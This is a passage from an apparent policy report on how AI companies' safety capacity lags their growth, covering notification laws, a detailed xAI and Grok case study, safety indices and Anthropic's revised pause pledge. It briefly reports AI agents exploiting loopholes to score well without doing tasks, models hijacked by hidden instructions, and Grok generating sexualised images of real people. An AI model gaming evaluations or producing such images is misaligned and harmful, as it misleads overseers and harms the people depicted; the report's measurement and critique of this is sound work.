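The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from releasing it. Large companies must explain how they protect unreleased weights and manage the dangers of internal use. But a company must report the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, even if a foreign state steals the company's most capable model.

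### When the transition period starts

The transition period starts when a model first has a dangerous ability for which the company lacks safeguards. That can happen before the model is finished, because companies usually save copies of the weights during training and a thief could steal one.

A fast-growing developer may not know exactly when its model becomes dangerous, because it may not yet have working tests of what the model can do. A regulator needs a date that is easier to establish, and the best one available is the start of the developer's first large training run. The developer knows that date, and it comes before most of the danger. The Commission's guidelines also treat the start of the large training run as the beginning of a model's life cycle.

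Preparation has to start before a company signs a large computing contract. Most of RAND's urgent security measures would take about a year, so a company that waits until then could finish training a model before the measures are in place. A funding round is therefore a good time for a regulator to ask the company about its plans, even if no other duties apply yet.

Public information isn't enough to date SSI's transition period. Google was reportedly supplying it with large quantities of chips in 2025, perhaps enough to train a capable model. In July 2026 SSI said its research was now worth scaling up, which suggests its largest training runs were still to come. The period could have begun in 2025, or it might not have begun by December 2026, particularly if the company has built its safeguards in time.

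### Which companies have to tell a regulator

The EU's notification duty applies closest to the start of training. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must currently notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

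Without the second condition, the company with 100,000 chips could cross the line after three days of training and continue for another two weeks before it had to tell anyone. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects companies to estimate the total before a large run starts and to give notice within two weeks if the estimate is above the line. The notice must include the estimated number of operations and how the company calculated it. If a company doesn't give notice, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine. The Commission says its powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026.

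A lab with no product may not have to notify regulators, because the EU AI Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or affects people's rights in the EU. A lab that used a model only to help design its next one would probably still fall outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on what the Act covers.

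New York's amended act covers the development stage. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The company must give its names, addresses and contacts and, if it is privately held, list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. A state office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

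But a company has to file only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. SSI could train a model of any size without filing. The companies that do file will already be well known, and they don't have to say in the statement what they are training or how much computing power they have. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Frontier developers with less revenue do have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so the state could first officially learn of a neolab from a report that one of its models has killed or injured someone.

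The United States briefly had a federal policy that could cover AI companies before they had revenue or a product. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order by President Biden, called for reports from companies developing the most powerful models or intending to. It also called for American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

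The Biden administration proposed detailed rules for both kinds of report but never finalized them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

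## Measuring the lag in one company: xAI from 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with AI laboratories that had started several years earlier. The company makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to users on Musk's social network, X. Outsiders know far more about xAI than about SSI because xAI has released products, made promises with dates attached and failed in public several times. This makes it a good test case for ways of measuring a safety lag.

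Nobody outside a company can observe its safety capacity directly, so a regulator has to measure it indirectly. Five indicators are fairly easy to find, though each can mislead: how many days late the company is on dated commitments, what share of its staff work on safety, how many models it has released without a safety report, how many incidents it has had, and how long it took to fix them.

### Money and safety side by side

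| Date | Money and ownership | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI | |
| May 2024 | $6 billion round | xAI signs the Seoul commitments |
| December 2024 | $6 billion round | |
| 10 February 2025 | | Draft safety framework, for future models only |
| March 2025 | Merger with X | |
| 10 May 2025 | | xAI misses its own date for an updated framework |
| July 2025 | | Grok posts antisemitic comments; xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report |
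| 20 August 2025 | | Final framework |
| September 2025 | More than $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation | xAI fires an engineer who says he had raised safety concerns |
| December 2025 | | Three senior safety leaders announce departures; X users get Grok's image editor; new framework on 30 December |
| January 2026 | $20 billion round | Wave of sexualised images; new restrictions; regulators open investigations |
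| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Reuters finds that Grok still produces such images |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market | New framework on 30 June |
| November 2026 | | Virginia and Oregon sue |

The $200 billion valuation comes from an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025). xAI was also trying to borrow $3.5 billion for data centres. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy xAI on 2 February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it listed on 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In October, SpaceX renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence.

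xAI was clearly not short of money after the spring of 2024. The safety column is harder to interpret because it mixes documents, departures and accidents.

### How late was the safety framework?

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI's framework was due by 10 February 2025. The draft that xAI (2025) published that day applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover any version of Grok that people were using. It gave example limits for eleven test results and left the actual limits for later. xAI said it planned to release an update within three months, by 10 May. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed that the date passed without a new version.

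The final framework from xAI (2025) carries the date 20 August 2025. Counting from 10 May, that is 21 days in May, 30 in June, 31 in July and 20 in August, or 102 days late. But other counts are just as easy to defend:

| Commitment | Due | Met | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, if a draft counts | 10 February | 10 February | 0 |
| Publish a framework, if only a final version counts | 10 February | 20 August | 191 |
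| Update the first draft within three months | 10 May | 20 August | 102 |
| Update the second draft within three months | 20 May | 20 August | 92 |

The last row is included because xAI (2025) issued another draft on 20 February that repeated the three-month promise. A company could postpone its due date indefinitely by reissuing its draft every few weeks. The 191-day count is the fairest here, because a document that covers no existing model can't fulfil the Seoul signatories' promise.

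A count of days also doesn't measure the quality of what the company finally delivered. The August framework was an improvement in some ways. It covered current models and described filters that block detailed help with particular steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. It also required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test.

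The only other numerical limit concerned honesty. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The February draft had used the same number as an example. ailabwatch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic kind of misalignment, in which an AI system works against the people who built it.

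Some of the wording became weaker over those six months. In February, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, and "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In August it wrote "may" in both places, and it would contact law enforcement only if it judged this warranted. The February draft had already qualified the whole list with "potentially", so the change from "would" to "may" weakened the commitments less than it suggests. Still, Stelling and colleagues found this kind of language across the industry.

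xAI was punctual when the law set the date. The framework of 30 December 2025, in which xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, came two days before that law took effect. The next version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and follows the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, about a month before the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models.

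The December document kept both of August's numerical limits and the sentence about planning to add more. It replaced xAI's earlier threshold for a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths, with California's, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In the June version, xAI added commitments to assess each frontier model fully at least once a year and to release a model only after finding its risks acceptable. It still says only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system. xAI published the documents by the legal deadlines, but it took a second law to get much new content into them.

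### Two or three people

For most of 2025, the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (The Washington Post, February 2026), attributes this figure to two people the reporters interviewed. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

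There is no reliable public headcount for xAI in 2025, so the share of its staff who worked on safety cannot be calculated reliably. That share would not mean much anyway, because it falls when a company hires salespeople, although its models become no more dangerous, and rises when a manager gives existing engineers safety job titles.

The number of users per team member is a closer measure of exposure. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 28 million for each member of a team of three. But the number of users is also a poor measure of how much damage a single user could do.

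It is also unclear whom to count. A small group of senior leaders at xAI shared responsibility for product safety and the model's behaviour, and X had its own safety teams. According to the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Musk has replied to criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX have no large separate safety department either. A company can spread safety work across its teams, and a regulator that counted only people with "safety" in their titles would miss that work.

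The arrangement does not seem to have worked at xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues found that safety staff at X had trouble knowing which xAI team to contact with a concern. Three of the senior leaders announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, the same month xAI built its image editor into X. Virginia says in its complaint against the company, as FOX 5 DC reports in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, that X had laid off about half of its trust-and-safety engineers in November. An annual average would not show that the company lost these people when it needed them most.

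### Missing reports and public incidents

AI developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with a major new model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as it had earlier versions. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, who called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had skipped testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

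A missing report is therefore evidence of secrecy, but only weak evidence that nobody did the tests. A company can also publish a long report on shallow tests. xAI published its first model card in August along with the final framework, which improved its record on this measure whether or not its testing had changed.

Incidents are harder to hide, at least for xAI. In May 2025 Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised new checks. On 4 July Musk announced an improved Grok, and within days it praised Hitler and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), members of Congress from both parties asked Musk what tests xAI ran before such updates.

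By mid-July xAI had apologised, changed Grok's instructions and published the details. The fix was quick, but a regulator that timed each repair separately would miss that the second incident came only seven weeks after the company had promised to prevent a repeat of the first.

Comparing incident counts between companies is riskier still. Much of what Grok writes appears publicly on X, where anyone can see a bad answer and share it, while people mostly use other chatbots in private. xAI makes this point in its own framework, arguing that public scrutiny helps it find problems sooner. A company with few known incidents may simply have had incidents that nobody saw. The count also gives one offensive comment in May 2025 the same weight as the events of that winter.

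### The image episode and the time to a fix

In December 2025, xAI let everyone with an X account edit pictures with Grok. Over the following weeks, users used it to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. Most of the people in the images were women, and some appeared to be children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* notes that these are estimates, not counts of illegal images. Another group, AI Forensics, started from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be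 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. AI Forensics used an AI model to judge ages, which adds some error.

Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. This does not directly contradict the estimates, since an image can be sexualised without showing nudity. Musk also said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" may sometimes produce an unexpected result, which the company fixes immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Forensics sample, because if more than half of the images were of this kind, users did not need hacking to produce them.

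In mid-January xAI said it had blocked Grok from producing images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. How long the fix took depends on when the clock starts and stops:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025, first day of the estimate | Mid-January 2026, xAI announces restrictions | A little over two weeks |
| 14 May 2025, press reports that Grok undresses women in photographs | Mid-January 2026 | Eight months |
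| 14 May 2025 | Not stopped by November 2026 | More than 18 months |

The May start date is better supported. Çelebi mentioned the problem that month in an article about the missed framework deadline. A person who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that they had often seen such requests since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post about the problem drew more than 27 million views.

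A regulator should treat the lag as over only when someone outside the company has tried to get round the fix and failed, because an announced fix may not work. In February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. In June Wired found dozens of non-consensual images on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), though some may have been old images that nobody had removed. Shortly before Virginia sued in November, its investigators used a test account and still got sexualised versions of ordinary photographs. When Grok refused a request, its reply identified the words that had triggered the filter.

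Virginia's complaint describes another safeguard that existed but did not work. Between September and December 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house that collects them. According to the state, more than 90% were initially unusable to police because xAI had left out basic information about the user and location, so the number of reports alone would have made xAI look more diligent than it was.

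### Where the investigations stand

The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not decided the case by 3 December. The law requires large platforms to assess their own risks every year. Vergnolle found that X had filed three such assessments, none of which covered Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X was fined €120 million under the same law in December 2025, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, in a case that predates the Grok investigation.

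Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself and then opened a formal investigation. In October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with the law, but it had not issued even a provisional finding. It also could not investigate image generation in the separate Grok app, because British law does not fully cover chatbots. The company restricted the app in Britain after Ofcom raised the matter, although Ofcom had no power to require this.

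The Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges in May, after Musk ignored a summons, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor has asked the judges to place Musk and the companies under formal investigation.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue the company. They accuse it of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy mode" for sexual content. Baltimore and more than a dozen individuals have also sued. After the two states filed, X's safety account replied that sexual deepfakes of real people break its rules and that it keeps improving its safeguards as users look for ways around them, according to 24tv.ua's *SpaceX обвинили в нарушении законов из-за интимных дипфейков, созданных Grok*. The company has sued at least two people it accuses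 of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

Eleven months after the images appeared, no regulator had ruled on them. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed that it had reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is 2.5% of what xAI raised in January 2026 alone. Losing customers could hurt more, and SpaceX told investors that it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

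### Unable or unwilling?

Some evidence suggests that xAI could not keep up. It was two years old when it merged with a social network in March 2025. By February 2026 it had lost half of its founders, and its general counsel, finance chief and head of product engineering had left within a year, according to Nolan (2026). Penrose's theory predicts trouble in a company that grows this fast while losing the people who know it best. Some tools were also inadequate. X found child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known ones, which does not work on new images made by Grok.

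The evidence that xAI did not want to keep up is stronger. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the image tools could produce illegal content. Over the same months, xAI asked staff to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual material and relaxed a rule that had told them to skip such material when training Grok. Musk was pushing to increase the time people spent with the chatbot. According to The Decoder, former employees told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

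Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes a similar claim in court. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his account is accurate, xAI removed some of its safety capacity in the same month that it raised $10 billion.

Many of these sources are former staff who spoke anonymously or people suing the company, and no court has tested their claims. But the Post obtained a copy of the waiver, and the release dates are not in dispute.

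The cost of a larger safety team also suggests that the lag was a choice. After the episode, xAI advertised several safety jobs, including one for its image tool. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), xAI's advertisement for that job, listed a salary of $180,000 to $440,000 a year. Fifty people at the top of that range would cost $22 million a year in salary, or 0.22% of the September 2025 round. Finding and training them would have taken time, and an advertisement does not show that anyone has filled the job. But xAI could have prevented this particular harm without new staff by keeping the image editor off X until its filters worked.

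It had a commercial reason not to. Worldwide downloads of the Grok app averaged 72% more per day in the first 19 days of January than in December. When X limited image editing to paying users in response to the outcry, its revenue from purchases in the mobile app rose 18% in a day, according to Virginia's complaint.

xAI's record fits two of the predictions that separate unwilling companies from unable ones. The company grew much richer without enlarging its safety team for most of 2025, and it lacked safeguards that were quick and cheap. The prediction about new rules fits only in part, because the laws of California and the EU brought new documents promptly while the image filters kept failing. Nobody can test what would happen if exposure stopped growing, because xAI's never did.

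Unwillingness is therefore the better explanation for the image episode, but it would be wrong to extend that explanation to everything xAI does. Sexualised images are a different problem from biological weapons or stolen model weights, and the frameworks of 2025 hardly dealt with such images. xAI might be better or worse prepared for those other dangers than this episode suggests.

xAI also cannot stand in for other young companies. It is well documented largely because it failed so publicly, and few startups have an owner with as much control as Musk or a social network on which to release a new tool overnight. Because xAI was both young and, on this evidence, reluctant, its record cannot show how a young company with more willing managers would have done, or whether an older one under the same owner would have behaved better.

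## Comparing companies: is the lag caused by youth or by choice?

Comparing companies of different ages is a better test of what causes the lag than studying xAI alone. If youth is the cause, companies' safety work should improve as they get older and richer. If the lag is a choice, age should matter little, and even inexpensive safeguards will often be missing.

### Scores and founding years

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average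 of its six area scores.

| Company | Started | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
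| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The three failing grades went to the three companies that started in 2023. One is American, one Chinese and one French, so nationality does not explain the pattern. If founding year had nothing to do with the grades, the three youngest of the nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of getting the three lowest grades.

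Among the other six companies, the older ones do not seem to score higher. Anthropic has the best score, and Meta, which is 17 years older and could afford almost any safety team, scores half as much. The three oldest companies in the table average 1.40, while OpenAI, Z.ai and Anthropic average 1.94.

Anthropic's lead is weaker evidence against the youth explanation than it looks. Its founders had already worked together at OpenAI, and in Penrose's theory managers' experience of working together matters, not the date their company was registered. But Mistral's founders also came from large laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Mistral has the lowest score.

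The survey column matches the scores as closely as age does. The five companies that answered the institute's questions all ranked above the four that did not. One indicator gives credit for answering, and the answers supply evidence for others, so part of a low score may reflect a missing response rather than poor safety work. Still, even a small company can answer 35 questions, so not answering was probably a choice. xAI had answered in earlier editions and stopped in 2026.

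The grades also showed little of the improvement with age that the youth explanation predicts. Between the winter and summer editions, only Meta's grade rose, while four fell. (OpenAI's fall is marginal, and the institute's own text still gives it a C+.) xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh during a period when it raised $20 billion and SpaceX bought it. Some of that drop may be due to the indicators the institute had added for major incidents and military use. The experts failed xAI on current harms, citing its sexualised images, but graded it above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on both risk assessment and safety frameworks.

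Nine companies are too few to show whether youth or choice causes the lag. The institute chose mainly companies with highly capable models already on the market, so it did not grade Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs or the other neolabs. A young company gets into the index only by growing extremely fast, so the table cannot separate the effects of youth and rapid growth. The experts also applied the same standard to every company, regardless of how dangerous its models are, and had too little public information to judge how well companies protect their model weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights and leave the safety controls to customers.

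An older but larger study found no clear advantage for older companies. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no items and checked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which signed alone in July 2024, scored 13.3%.

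The first group had two more months to act, but both had at least 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. The first group included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the second included Adobe and Salesforce, for which AI models are a smaller part of the business.

The same scores differ little by founding year. The six companies founded in 2015 or later average about 53%, and so do the ten older ones. This result depends on the cutoff year, since counting OpenAI as an older company would put the younger ones about nine points behind the older ones. But Apple, which scored lowest, was founded in 1976.

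Tests of the models give similarly mixed results. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet other Google models were the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they process. Neither a company's age nor a general unwillingness to spend can explain why it is among the best on one kind of safety and among the worst on another.

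### Missing safeguards, cheap and expensive

It is more informative to ask which safeguards are missing, and whether these include quick and cheap ones.

Companies in the White House study scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic had publicly described a programme to detect threats from its own staff. This partly fits the inability explanation, because good security takes years to build. But the companies with zero included Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple, which have had the time and money to build it. Some signatories hardly train models at all, and the study may also understate what companies do, since it counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

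The companies also scored low on their promise to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems. They averaged 34%, and half scored zero. A reward scheme is fairly quick to set up, and it works only if outsiders know about it, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the low scores. All sixteen companies had published information about what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. This pattern suggests that companies start with the measures that benefit them commercially.

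Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks, and their grades allow a similar comparison because some parts of risk management have more room for improvement than others.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (security and other safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
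| Analysis (setting and measuring limits) | 17% | 39% |

A company that copied every company's best work on risk analysis would still score only 39%, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues call this an innovation problem. They think governance may be an adoption problem, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to divide these responsibilities. Even so, eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A company could appoint a risk executive long before it could build a secure data centre, but the executive would need good test results to be of much use.

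The governance scores do not rise with age either. xAI scored 16%, slightly ahead of Meta at 15% and Google DeepMind at 12%. G42, an Emirati company that started in 2018, scored 38%, but SaferAI, the nonprofit that carried out the study, had helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not what they did. Amazon scored zero for internal audit, for example, although a company of its size almost certainly has internal auditors for its accounts. xAI got credit for promising to publish test results, then released Grok 4 without a safety report. The study is also not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's index, which used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade companies' frameworks.

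### Pledges that weakened as companies grew

Following the same company over several years avoids some of the problems of comparing different ones. Anthropic has the longest record. It published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, when it was two years old. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

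The policy seems to have helped Anthropic build safety capacity. In May 2025, twenty months after publishing it, the company introduced stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards and said the cost had been reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

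On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It gave several reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety.
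- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for much more capable models. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was not yet possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues against pausing alone because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

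Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In the remaining case, a close race against at least one careless rival, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause, though the temptation to continue is probably greatest then.

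Some people had understood the original promise as binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said it was binding.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. Google DeepMind's allows it to justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors have already released, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for that change. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had a similar one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, has defended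 flexible thresholds, arguing that fixed ones could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

OpenAI also dropped at least one other early promise. Its first framework included a dedicated effort to identify kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's later version, and found almost no such effort in any of them. By June 2026 OpenAI had grown enough to file preliminary papers for a stock market listing, which it postponed in September.

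Youth cannot explain why the four companies weakened their pledges, because all of them had more money and experience by then than when they made them. Inability is part of the reason, since no company can yet provide the strongest security on RAND's scale. But Anthropic did not promise to wait until it could. A promise to pause is easy to make while the models it covers are years away, and Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards for its highest levels mostly undefined. A neolab's early promises deserve the same caution, because the company has not yet had to give up anything to keep them.

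Companies were strengthening other parts of their safety documents over the same period. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, produced fuller frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached. This fits the prediction that once a rule binds all companies, they quickly produce what they had put off. However, the evidence is mostly about documents, which are the easiest part of safety capacity to produce.

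### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, just over three years after its first framework. It raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* It had 5,300 employees and a market value of more than $1 trillion. If age and money were enough to close the lag, Anthropic should have closed it by then.

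Anthropic's safety capacity had grown. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, 87 days early. Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself, but it still met a dated commitment while growing very fast.

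Yet within weeks of the listing, Anthropic said it needed more time. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

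The number of issues doesn't show how serious they were. But a company worth a trillion dollars still had a backlog of security work, and it dealt with part of that backlog by taking people off other tasks. As in Penrose's theory, it was short of experienced staff, not money. Its managers could choose how to use those staff, and for at least six weeks they put more of them on security. A company with no interest in safety probably wouldn't have done this while new shareholders were watching.

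Competition still seems to limit how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen later. The difference of 46 to 76 days gives a rough idea of how much caution a company may give up when no rule binds its rivals.

The listing could make it harder for Anthropic to delay future models. A trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint four of its seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that investors will have reasons to press the company if safety decisions hurt its share price. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary and would not bend to business pressure. In the spring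 the company had held back its Mythos model for months, but Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that the company believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time.

Meanwhile, the safety capacity Anthropic needs is probably growing faster. A November METR assessment, cited by NPR, found that the company's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, mostly because AI tools were helping its researchers. In the simple model of the lag, a company that had settled at 59% of the capacity it needs would fall to 42% if the growth rate of its exposure doubled, even if it kept building capacity as diligently as before. Exposure need not rise in step with capability, but a developer whose models improve faster will have to build safeguards faster to keep meeting the same share of its need.

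Youth probably explains part of why new companies start so far behind on safety, but Meta's D+ and the weakened pledges show that companies don't necessarily catch up as they get older and richer. Anthropic made progress by setting dated goals and delaying its next model, but it could reverse either decision. A regulator that gives a young company a few years' grace therefore has no good reason to assume the company will be ready at the end of that period.

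## Choosing the threshold that brings a company under the rules

A company's age is a poor guide to whether it is ready for safety rules, and lawmakers have mostly used measures of size instead: revenue, training compute, spending and company valuation. Google is large by all of these measures, but a neolab can be very large by one and very small by another.

Take an invented company with 60 staff, no revenue and no affiliates. In March 2026 it raised $3 billion at a $30 billion valuation. It spends $1.2 billion a year on developing AI, and on 1 October 2026 it began a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes

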